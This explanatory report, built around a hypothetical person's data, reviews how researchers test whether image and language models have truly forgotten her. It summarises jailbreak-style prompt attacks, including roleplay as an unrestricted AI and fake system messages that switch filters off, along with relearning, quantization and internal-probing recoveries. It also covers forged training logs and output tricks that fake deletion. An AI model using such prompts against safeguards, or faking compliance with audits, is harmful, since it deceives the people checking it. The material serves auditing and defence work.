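Most developers of large models will not have a reference model trained without the person's images, but they can still compare how often the edited model learns that person's face and the faces of similar strangers. If it learns Odile's face 52% of the time and the strangers' faces 33% of the time, there is reason to suspect it has not forgotten her. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a reference model, because her crooked nose may make her face easier to learn, and only such a model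 can show whether it does.

The excess can also be negative. If the edited model drew Odile in just 5% of attempts with ten photographs, while the reference drew her in 31% and both models learned strangers equally well, the edit would have made the model unusually bad at drawing her in particular. She might welcome that, but a model that had never seen her would be no worse at drawing her than at drawing other strangers. The edited model would therefore still handle her differently from someone it had never seen.

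An excess of 19 points wouldn't disprove the claim about Burin 4, even if the full-sized model gave the same result, because the claim covers only testers who have no access to the weights and supply no picture of Odile. Textual inversion falls outside those limits, but prompts from Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk would count against the claim if they worked in the app. With an excess of 19 points, though, the developer couldn't claim that nothing of her face remains in the weights.

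## Trying to recover the person from a language model

In one respect, Odile's diagnosis is easier to test for than her face. Many attacks on image models start from photographs of her, whereas a tester can ask Burin's chatbot about her illness without supplying the answer. But an illness is far easier to guess than a face. A chatbot trained on no text about Odile might still answer that a retired stone carver has silicosis, and a tester who keeps asking will collect many guesses. So the developer again needs to compare the results with those from a reference model that was never trained on her data.

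### Rewording the question

A tester with an ordinary account can look for wording that draws out information the edit was meant to remove. In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, published a test of this on TOFU's invented authors. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on all 200 authors, then used four methods to make copies of the model forget two authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and Nikolai Abilov.

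A second language model wrote attack prompts in eight styles for the 40 questions about these two authors and rewrote the prompts that failed. A third model scored the responses as before, and any score above 0.2 out of 1 counted as a successful attack.

| Attack | What the prompt does | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | Tells the model it is an unrestricted AI | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
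| Authority | Says the question is for academic research | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| System injection | Imitates a system message that turns filters off | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Direct | Asks for the full answer from the training data | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Hypothetical | Imagines a world where all information is free | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | Asks about a set of possible answers | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
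| Structured reasoning | Asks for an organized answer or its key points | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Completion | Presents an encyclopedia entry to finish | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Forget Quality before the attacks | | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |

The same attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time before any unlearning, so even the most resistant method lowered the rate by only about 15 percentage points. Yet three of the four methods had a Forget Quality above 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. In Microsoft's November announcement of the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), the same researchers describe a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

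The gap is probably real, but the study can't establish how large it is. One reason is that the judge makes mistakes. Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The SimNPO model's answer gave their jobs as architect and journalist, and the judge scored it 0.739. The manual review agreed with the judge on seven of ten responses, but four of the ten revealed nothing, and the judge had flagged two of those four. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten to cover different cases, so these counts can't be used to estimate the judge's overall error rate.

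They also report that, over 1,280 responses, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.924 with the number of words a response shares with the true answer. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because the false answer about the parents contains 11 of the 14 words in the true one.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one such error, as they do in prompt searches on image models. If the judge wrongly flags one false answer in five, an attacker with five tries would succeed 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time on a model with no knowledge of either author.

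Some of the successes were probably guesses. The study's main example is the SimNPO model's answer that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. Another response counted as a leak for describing him as male. But the AltPO model answered that he had received the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, and the NPO model repeated word for word a long sentence about how the professions of Abilov's parents shaped his writing. These responses can't be guesses, so those two models had clearly kept some of what they learned.

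To calculate Forget Quality, one needs results from a model trained without the two authors, but Gupta and colleagues don't report attacking such a model. Without that figure, nobody can say how much of the 72.8% is memory. If the never-trained reference had scored 20% under the same attacks, NPO would have removed

(87.5 − 72.8) / (87.5 − 20) = 22%

of the recoverable knowledge. If the reference had scored 60%, the same result would mean that NPO had removed 53% of it.

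It is also unclear how much the clever wording contributed. The "direct" prompts hardly differ from an ordinary question, yet they succeeded about 80% of the time. Gupta and colleagues don't report the judge's verdicts on the plain English questions, so the models may have been revealing some answers even without the clever wording. With only 40 questions, Forget Quality could have missed this.

### A stricter judge and a longer search

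Gupta and colleagues adapted their procedure from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which used 400 questions about 20 authors and a smaller Llama model. The search begins with the plain question. An attacking model writes 1,500 variations, a judge scores the responses, and the attacking model rewrites the 20 most promising prompts. This continues for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. Rybak and colleagues told their judge to accept only the exact answer or a very close paraphrase.

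The table compares success rates for the four methods that both teams tested:

| Method | Plain question | 1,000 samples, no rewriting | Full REBEL search | Gupta and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 45.25% | 60.00% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 1.50% | 13.25% | 30.00% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.50% | 84.3% |

RMU was the most resistant of the four in one study and the least resistant in the other. The studies used different models, numbers of authors, searches and judges, so neither ranking is a safe guide for Burin. The finding that a test with plain questions can miss a great deal does carry over. SimNPO went from 2% to 45% just because the tester kept sampling.

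In REBEL, attacks succeeded least often against gradient difference, at a rate of 8.25%. But the model's published answer to one plain question contains only line breaks and quotation marks, so the low rate may partly reflect damage to the model rather than forgetting.

REBEL's prompts can also give away the information they are meant to recover. The attacking model is given the true answer and instructed not to put it in the prompt. But in one published example, about where the invented author Hina Ameen grew up, the rewritten prompts mention her childhood in Karachi, which is the answer. (The tested model had already said "Karachi" in response to the plain question, and the judge had missed it.) In another example, the prompt asks for a diary entry in which Abilov explores "his identity" and the challenges in "his community". The response describes him as a member of the LGBTQ+ community,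 which a model that had never read about him could have written.

Even if the judge wrongly accepts only one response in 10,000, a search through 4,220 prompts has a 34% chance of at least one false success. Rybak and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found no false positives among the highest scores, but found at least one in the wider results. In that case, the "hidden" answer was that no information was available about an author's next book, and the judge accepted an invented title as a leak.

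Burin's developer can avoid most of this by using an attacking model that has no information about the diagnosis. The developer should discard any prompt that mentions dust, lungs or carving, since the claim about Burin 4 covers only testers who give no such hints. It should then repeat each successful prompt with an invented woman's name in place of Odile's. If the chatbot says that she has silicosis too, the prompt produced the answer, and the answer isn't evidence that the chatbot retains anything about Odile.

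### Asking in another language

The 2.95% leak rate that Gupta and colleagues found in seven other languages isn't comparable to the 72.8% figure. The foreign-language questions were plain translations with no attack wording, and the team counted leaks by shared words instead of using the judge. Translating the questions back into English suggested that 279 of 280 had kept their meaning, so bad translation probably doesn't explain the low rate.

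A fair comparison would also translate the authority and completion prompts, and would use the languages in which the model learned the facts. TOFU describes its fictitious authors only in English. If a French newspaper wrote about Odile's illness, French prompts might recover that fact better than English ones, even though the developer's forget set was in English.

### Showing the chatbot a photograph

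Many chatbots accept images, so a user can upload a portrait of Odile and ask what illness this woman has without typing the name the developer trained against.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested this with 250 real subjects, including people, landmarks and films. They chose subjects that the unedited models could identify from both a name and a picture, then wrote two versions of each question. One gives the name, such as "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?" The other shows a picture and asks about the person in it. They trained some copies of each model to forget with text alone and others with text and pictures. The test pictures were different from those used in training.

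The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images, still answered correctly about the subjects it was supposed to forget:

| Method | Text training, asked by name | Text training, asked with picture | Picture training, asked by name | Picture training, asked with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 85.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 52.4% |
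| Preference for false answers | 58.9% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 56.0% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 71.0% | 62.9% | 45.2% |
| Refusal training | 52.9% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 48.8% |

After text-only training with NPO, the model was much less likely to answer correctly when asked about a person by name, but it still answered correctly 71% of the time when shown a picture. Training with pictures carried over to questions by name somewhat better. Liu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a model four times as large.

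In one example, the text-trained NPO model answered that it didn't know exactly where Taylor Swift was born, but when shown her picture, it correctly answered "West Reading". The picture doesn't contain her birthplace, so this is better evidence of memory than most photograph-based attacks on image models provide.

NPO also reduced correct answers about subjects the model was supposed to keep. After text training, these fell from 82.3% to 67.4% when the question named the subject, so part of the decline for forgotten subjects is general damage to the model. Even in the best case, the model answered almost half the questions about the forgotten subjects. Liu and colleagues don't give separate results for people.

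Burin's developer should first check whether the unedited chatbot recognizes Odile from a photograph. If it doesn't, a failure to recognize her after unlearning is not evidence that the unlearning worked. The picture should be a plain portrait, because one taken in her workshop would reveal her trade.

*删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王敏, 2026), a news report, describes a benchmark that also tests whether unlearning damages a model's ability to answer questions about what an image shows. Researchers at Hefei University of Technology in China made 1,000 profiles of invented people, each with a generated face and private details such as a job and salary. They asked models about the private details and about things visible in the picture. After one existing unlearning method, a model repeated one word when asked where a person lived, and gave the same word when asked about the person's hair colour. This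 model would have scored excellently on a test that counted only how many private details it revealed.

The team's own method trains the model to answer "I don't know". Team leader Shi Zenglin acknowledged that this answer may only be a learned refusal, so the team also tried to coax out the details. According to 王敏, the model had more difficulty stating them accurately. This is evidence that the model resists those particular attempts, but it doesn't prove that the details were removed.

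### Reading the answer inside the model

A tester who has the weights can search them for an answer that the model never gives. Anthropic published such a test on 25 November 2026, according to the Chinese press report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026). The test covered 23 models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge, not facts about people, but the same techniques could be tried on Odile's diagnosis.

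In the usual test of this knowledge, the model chooses A, B, C or D. Some unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

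Next, they looked for what was hiding the answers. After gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, the correct answer seemed to take the lead partway through the layers and lose it near the end. Two other methods had shifted the model's internal activity in one particular direction whenever it read a cybersecurity question. Removing that shift raised the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state also brought some answers back.

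The restored neurons come from the original model, so they might contain some of its knowledge. Removing a single direction is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. One direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so those answers must have been elsewhere in the model.

For Odile, the tester could record the probability of "silicosis" after each layer. This probability might rise for any stone carver, so a high value isn't enough by itself. Suppose it peaks at 30% for Odile. If it also peaks at around 30% for twenty invented carvers, the model is probably using general medical knowledge. If it peaks at 4% for them, the model probably retains some information about her.

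The tester should do this with several different statements of the fact. Jia and colleagues examined forgetting metrics, including a mid-layer reading, and found none that gave consistent results for both the targeted texts and closely related ones.

### Rounding the weights

Companies often store a model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. This process, called *quantization*, rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. In 2024, researchers found that it could undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites that work as reporting recovery of up to 83%.

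They attribute the effect to the size of the changes. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest gap between rounding levels is about 0.00084. Unlearning that spreads its changes over all the weights moves each one by only about 0.000001. Only about one weight in 840 therefore lies close enough to a boundary to cross it, and the rest round to the same level as the original weights would have.

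Their own experiments recovered much less than 83%. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, rounding raised the scores of models unlearned by gradient-based methods by at most about 5 to 7 percentage points. Methods whose unlearning held after rounding had often changed the model very little, so there was hardly anything to undo.

Sadhu and colleagues then designed a method, MANSU, to make the changes large enough to last:

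1. It finds the layers that contribute most to the answers in the forget set. The resulting edit covers about 3.2% of the weights.
2. It trains only those layers, and skips the individual weights that matter most for the retain set.
3. It enlarges every change that is too small. If a weight has moved by Δ, and |Δ| is less than the gap δ, the method replaces Δ with δ · Δ/|Δ|, which has the same sign but the size of the gap.

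With MANSU, the model's biology test score fell another 4 points after rounding instead of rising, and its general knowledge score stayed within 3 points of the original model's.

Sadhu and colleagues' guarantee of survival is weaker than it sounds, because the 16 levels aren't evenly spaced and δ is the smallest gap between them. A weight where the gaps are wider could move by δ and still round to its old level. Their code also uses an approximate value of δ. They tested the method on hazardous knowledge and memorized text, not on facts about people.

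Quantization adds no information about Odile. If Burin's chatbot starts to name her illness after rounding, and doesn't do the same for invented carvers, the fact was almost certainly already in the weights. Customers may be using a rounded version without knowing it, so the developer has to test every version it serves or publishes.

### Training on some facts and testing others

If a tester trains the edited chatbot on Odile's blog and it then reveals her diagnosis, the result proves nothing, because any model could learn the diagnosis that way. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning attack that avoids this problem:

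1. Collect facts that the model has supposedly forgotten and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Divide them at random into a training set T and a test set V.
3. Train the unlearned model on T.
4. Ask it about V.

If unlearning only suppressed the facts, training on T may undo the suppression for all of them, including those in V. The training data doesn't contain the answers to V, so if the model gives them after this training, they must still have been in the model.

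The design follows from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, if Odile had had asthma instead of silicosis, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

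Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each run they trained on 628 facts and tested on another 157, such as the years of historical events. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

For facts that the model had learned in its main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Part of that is due to guessing. The questions had four options, so if the original model scored 70%, a model that remembered none of the facts and guessed would still have a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 70 = 36%.

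Invented birthdays gave a different result. Deeb and Roger generated random names and birth years and taught them to the model in a short extra round of training. The recovery rate was below 35% after unlearning with gradient difference or false answers, but still high after unlearning with RMU. When they ran the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays, its accuracy reached only 31.2%, which is close to guessing, so the attack wasn't teaching the model the answers.

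This matters for TOFU because a model also learns about the authors in it during a short extra round of training. Facts learned that way may be easier to remove than those from a model's main training, where Burin learned about Odile. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of such facts and left the question open.

They also checked whether the attack could find facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model birthdays while keeping the later half of its layers fixed, then unlearned some people's birthdays by changing only the later half, so the information had to survive in the earlier half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%. The attack can still fail if unlearning hides each fact separately, because undoing one edit then doesn't restore the other facts.

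### Whether the loss is reversible

Those results come from 2024 models and methods. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, extended the question to models that have handled up to 100 removal requests in succession. They sorted the outcomes by whether retraining could restore the forgotten material and whether unlearning had damaged the rest of the model:

| | Little other damage | Severe general damage |
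|---|---|---|
| Retraining restores it | The usual result of a single request | Common after repeated requests |
| Retraining doesn't restore it | The goal, which they appear to have reached in one case | The model breaks permanently |

One experiment tested a single unlearning request, making a 6-billion-parameter model forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent with a retain term lowered the model's accuracy on that material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One round of training on the forgotten material raised it to about 77%. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's because the training supplied the answers.

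Xu and colleagues also retrained models on data from the retain set or on unrelated data. Accuracy still improved, but more slowly. If a fact about Odile comes back after training on unrelated text, the model can't have learned it from that text.

After repeated erasure requests had badly damaged a model, jailbreak prompts, quantization and worked examples in the prompt failed to restore the lost material, but retraining sometimes restored it. A developer that processes erasure requests every month could therefore mistake a damaged model for one that has forgotten the person. Before treating a failed attack as evidence of forgetting, the developer should check that the model can still answer questions about other people.

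### Knowing where the facts are stored

Nobody knows which of Burin's weights hold Odile's diagnosis, so nobody can check directly whether an edit changed them. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters so that they knew which weights held each group's data. The training data described 1,200 invented people in six groups, and text about a group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group. The models learned email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

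Boglioni and colleagues then had the models forget some of these people and measured whether each method had edited the right weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of editing than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, the best of the three existing methods. A version of gradient difference that was given the locations of the right weights in advance scored 0.915.

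They then ran a relearning attack similar to Deeb and Roger's, training the edited models to answer questions about other people. Afterward they asked about each of 100 forgotten people 200 times and counted how many email addresses the models produced at least once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods that try to locate knowledge before editing it, leaked many addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the version given the right weights to edit leaked the fewest.

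That pattern suggests that precise edits last longer. But email addresses are an imperfect test, because they often contain the person's name and 200 attempts allow many guesses. Phone and licence numbers are much harder to guess, and for those SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the version given the right weights. So an edit can apparently miss most of the weights that store a fact and still make it hard to recover. The models are also artificial, and in an ordinary model, facts about one person may be spread across weights that also serve many other purposes.

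### A relearning test for Odile

Burin's developer can't repeat LACUNA's measurement, but it can use the same kind of attack. If it removed Odile in a batch of 200 people, it can train a private copy of the edited chatbot on facts about the other 199 and then ask that copy about her. None of the training facts should concern stone carvers, lung disease or her sister Agathe.

If Odile was the only person removed, the developer has to train the model on other forgotten facts about her, such as her birthplace or the year she restored the abbey door. The developer must leave out her trade, which would make the diagnosis easy to guess. Because the diagnosis provides only one test question, the developer should also hold back as many unrelated facts about her as it can find.

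Training of this kind makes a chatbot more likely to answer, and so more likely to guess. The developer should therefore ask the retrained copy the same questions about invented people. Even if the copy says "silicosis" in 40 of 100 answers about Odile and in 3 of 100 about invented women of her age, the claim about Burin 4 would still stand, because it doesn't cover people who can change the weights. But if customers can fine-tune the chatbot through the API, they could run much the same attack with an ordinary account, and the developer would have to state whether its claim covers them.

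## Comparing with a model that never saw the person, and proving the deletion was done

Many of the recovery attacks on Burin 4 are informative only if the tester also runs them on a reference model that was never trained on the person's data. Two models trained on the same data still end up with different weights, because chance affects the starting weights and the order of the training data. The formal standard for unlearning therefore compares probabilities across many possible training runs instead of requiring the edited model and the reference to be identical.

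### How close the two models must be

Researchers borrowed the standard from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, state it roughly as follows. Let U be the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure, and R a model produced without the forget set. The procedure meets the standard if, for every set S of possible models,

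Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality holds with U and R swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two kinds of model apart. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical, which researchers call exact unlearning.

The set S can stand for anything a tester might check, such as all chatbots that answer "silicosis" when asked about Odile's illness. Suppose the developer trained Burin's chatbot many times without her data, and 2% of the resulting chatbots gave this answer as a guess. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the share of edited chatbots that give it can be at most

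1.65 × 2% + 0.1% = 3.4%.

The limit rises quickly with ε:

| ε | e^ε | Largest permitted share of edited chatbots that answer "silicosis" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 40.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

In the last row, the first inequality would allow a value above 100%, so the limit comes from the swapped inequality. A developer who advertises "certified unlearning" with ε = 5 guarantees almost nothing about this answer.

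The other number, δ, allows for outright failure. A procedure that retrains properly 999 times in 1,000 and returns the original model the other time meets the standard with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001.

The standard describes a procedure, but Burin's developer has only one edited chatbot. The developer would need about 2,100 chatbots trained without Odile's data, and as many edited ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 2% and 3.4%. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) says that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited.

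The standard also doesn't measure the model's quality. In Sarmasarkar and colleagues' version, R can come from any procedure that uses only the retained data, so a developer who replaced the model with random weights would get a perfect score.

### Substitutes for retraining

A developer who can't afford one extra training run, let alone thousands, can instead train a small version of the model twice, with and without Odile's data. The developer then applies the unlearning method to the version trained with her data and compares the result with the other. This comparison is sound for the small model, but a good result may not carry over to Burin 4, because a large model may have memorized a blog post that a small one never learned.

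The developer can also plant records. Before training, it writes pages about 200 invented stone carvers and tosses a coin for each to decide whether their pages go into the training data. After training, it makes the model unlearn the carvers it included and compares them with the carvers it left out. Because chance decided who went in, the carvers left out show how the model handles people it never saw, and the developer needs no second model. It has to plan this before the main training. If it adds the invented carvers in a short extra round afterwards, they may be easier to remove than Odile, as Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays were.

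The choice of test questions matters even with a proper reference. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught language models made-up facts and compared the unlearned models with matched retrained ones. The usual criterion requires the two to agree on the questions used in training. Models that met it still had an error on held-out facts 2.82 nats lower than a model that had never learned them. A nat is a unit of log-probability, so the unlearned models gave the true answer about 17 times (e^2.82) the probability that the other model did.

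A third option is to reduce how much has to be retrained. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025), a survey of verification methods, describes SISA, which divides the training data into separate parts called shards, trains a model on each, and combines their outputs. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

Suppose Burin had 20 shards. If all of Odile's thousand photographs were in one shard, the developer would have to retrain only a twentieth of the system. If they were scattered at random, they would almost certainly be in all 20 shards, and the developer would have to retrain everything. To keep her photographs together, the developer would need to know from the start which records concern her, and OpenAI told the Dutch complainant that it doesn't index its training data by person. Each shard's model would also learn from only a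 twentieth of the data, which could make the whole system worse at drawing anyone.

### Why proofs for simple models don't carry over

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical proof that they meet the standard. Many of these proofs assume a convex loss, meaning that the training error forms a single bowl as the weights vary. When the developer removes some data, the lowest point of the bowl moves, and the slope and curvature at the old lowest point indicate where it went:

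θ′ = θ + H⁻¹g

Here θ is the old set of weights, g is the gradient of the error on the removed data, and H (the Hessian) is the curvature of the error on the remaining data.

For example, a model with one weight, trained on 2, 4 and 9 with squared error divided by two, learns their average, θ = 5. To remove the 9, the developer computes g = 5 − 9 = −4 and H = 2, because two numbers remain. The formula gives 5 − 4/2 = 3, which is the average of 2 and 4. For other convex losses the result is approximate, so the methods add random noise to mask the remaining error.

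A neural network's error surface has many valleys, and the curvature at the bottom of one is little help in predicting which valley training would have reached without Odile's data. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) adds that the Hessian approximation is hard to control in deep networks and that no available formula bounds the resulting change in predictions.

### Guessing which records the model saw

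Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested whether such proofs survive on neural networks. Their audit uses *membership inference*, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data:

1. The auditor chooses at random which half of a pool of records goes into the training data. The other half stays out.
2. The developer's procedure trains a model and then unlearns the half that went in.
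3. The auditor looks at the unlearned model's outputs and guesses which records were in that half, skipping the doubtful ones.
4. If unlearning is perfect, about half the guesses are right. A statistical formula converts any excess into a lower bound on ε.

To guess whether a record was unlearned or never seen, the auditor first repeats the procedure many times with and without it in the training data, and notes the models' confidence scores for it. Suppose the score for one of Odile's photographs averages 3 if the model learned and then unlearned it, and 2 if the model never saw it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A score of 3.5 is then e ≈ 2.7 times as likely if the photograph was unlearned than if it was never seen. That is weak evidence on its own, but the combined evidence from thousands of records can be decisive.

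One of the methods audited on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, was Hessian-based and had a proof for convex losses. Its ε was at least 142.5 with 95% confidence, the highest value in the study. Fine-tuning on the retained images, which comes with no guarantee, scored 81.5. An ε of 142.5 permits practically anything, since e^142.5 is about 10⁶². The proof may be correct, but it assumes a convex loss, and this network's loss was not convex.

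Two certified methods whose proofs cover neural networks passed. One of them, model clipping, combines noisy training steps that limit the size of the weights with noise-free fine-tuning on the retained data. It scored about zero even with settings that gave a very weak guarantee, ε = 100,000. Either the method forgets far better than its guarantee requires, or the audit isn't sensitive enough to detect what the model still remembers. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence than a failure.

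The results also varied with the data. Gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning scored 79.5 on the images but 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) used a different membership test and found that most approximate methods fail to protect both the unlearned and the retained records adequately. Trying to make a model forget Odile might therefore leave both Odile and the people who stay in the data exposed.

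### Why these guesses are weak on large models

Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit needed 60 runs of training and unlearning for each heuristic method, which is feasible only for small models. Without those runs, a tester can't measure how a large language model would have scored Odile's blog post if the post hadn't been in its training data.

The signal is also much weaker, because a large model may be trained on a blog post only once or twice among billions of others, which changes the post's score very little. If the averages in the photograph example were 2.1 and 2 instead of 3 and 2, a score of 3.5 would be only 1.16 times as likely for a post that was in the training data as for one that wasn't.

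The GapVeil paper (Tiwary et al.) reviews earlier studies and concludes that membership inference gives weak and confounded signals on language models. For example, a tester might compare Odile's post with posts written after the training data was collected, which the model can't have seen. But those posts also discuss newer events and use newer words, and either could explain a difference in scores.

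A low score wouldn't show that the model has forgotten the diagnosis. Membership inference tests only whether a particular text was in the training data, and the model could have learned the diagnosis from the newspaper article about Agathe.

### Google's two-sample and three-sample tests

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, take a more direct approach. Ribero works at Google Research, and their method compares samples from the edited model with samples from a retrained one:

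1. Collect outputs from both kinds of model.
2. Calculate how different the two collections are.
3. Shuffle the outputs between the collections many times and recalculate. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

One of their measures of difference, the hockey-stick divergence, matches the formal standard:

HS = max over S of (Pr[U ∈ S] − e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S])

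This divergence is the smallest δ for which the first inequality holds. If ε = 0.5 and 5% of edited chatbots name Odile's illness, compared with 2% of retrained ones, the divergence is at least 5% − 1.65 × 2% = 1.7%, which is 17 times the permitted δ of 0.1%.

Ribero and colleagues trained a small image classifier and used several simplified procedures to make it forget ten images. They also retrained it without those images, but with a different batch size (the number of images per training step) or half as many steps. A good test should pass the retrained classifiers, since the ten images weren't in their training data, but the two-sample test often failed them.

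They therefore proposed a three-sample test, which adds the original model O. It flags a failure only if there is significant evidence against

distance(U, R) ≤ distance(U, O),

which says that the edited model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original. The table shows how often each test flagged a failure:

| Procedure | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|
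| Retraining, half as many steps | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining, different batch size | 40% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning (deleting some weights) | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening (shrinking weights tied to the forgotten images) | 10% | 100% |
| Training on random labels for the forgotten images | 0% | 0% |

The three-sample test corrects the false alarms, but it is easy to pass. An edited model that is 0.49 units from the retrained model and 0.50 from the original passes, although it may have kept nearly half of what it should have lost. A badly damaged model that is far from both can also pass. Because deletion is presumed successful until the evidence contradicts it, a developer who collects too few samples is more likely to pass.

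The three-sample test measures distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which works well for broad differences. But Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, warns that MMD may completely miss the case where one person's data changes the output only for a very specific prompt, which is the kind of trace Odile would leave. A tester using this method should draw the samples from prompts about her, because her effect would disappear in a sample of ordinary requests. The test also still requires a retrained model, which is the main expense.

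All these tests are reliable only if the developer isn't trying to get around them. Yang and Yeung built models that subtract 10 from the raw score of each forbidden answer, which divides its odds by about 22,000. This trick removes nothing from the model, yet it defeated their complete set of output tests in 12 of 45 cases.

### Why the weights can't show what went into them

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's weights or training records is not enough for an auditor to verify that a person's data was deleted, because different datasets can produce the same model.

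Training usually changes each weight according to the average effect of a small batch of examples. Suppose a photograph of Odile pushes one weight by +3 and the other photograph in its batch pushes it by −1, for an average of +1. Two photographs of strangers that push the weight by +0.5 and +1.5 have the same average, so they would change it by the same amount. A real model has billions of weights, so an exact match is unlikely, but a close one may be good enough.

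The developer could exploit this with a training log. Thudi and colleagues consider a log that records the data used in each training step and the weights saved after it. An auditor repeats the steps and accepts small discrepancies, because different chips round numbers differently. To fake a deletion, the developer takes the original log and replaces every batch that includes Odile with one that doesn't but produces nearly the same change in the weights. The forged log shows a valid way to reach the existing weights without her photographs, so the developer can claim to have retrained the model without changing it.

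Thudi and colleagues demonstrated such forgeries on standard models and datasets. They conclude that no property of the weights proves unlearning, and that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it ran. Even a method with a valid (ε, δ) proof needs outside evidence that the developer used it.

This argument is about where the weights came from, not what the model can do. If Burin 4 draws Odile's face from her name alone, she has a valid complaint about its output regardless of what is in the log. Whether the forgery works also depends on how much discrepancy the auditor accepts. A forgery for a large image model trained on distinctive pictures might need a larger discrepancy than one for the small models used in such experiments.

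### Proving that the procedure ran

Cryptography can let outsiders check the procedure without trusting the developer. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues explain in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* why simpler schemes fail. If the developer hands over the weights and the remaining data, it may have forged the connection between them. If it proves only that it ran the unlearning step, it may have lied about the original training. If it proves both, it can still put the deleted record back in the next round.

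Their protocol covers the model's whole history:

1. The developer starts with an empty dataset. After each update, it publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the current model and dataset so that the developer can't secretly change them later.
2. Each time it adds data, it supplies a proof that it trained the model on that data with the agreed program. The proof is a SNARK, a short piece of data that others can check much faster than they could repeat the computation.
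3. When Odile asks for a deletion, the developer proves that it ran the agreed unlearning program.
4. It also proves to her that her record isn't in the new dataset. Because the proofs form a chain, it can't add the record again without detection.

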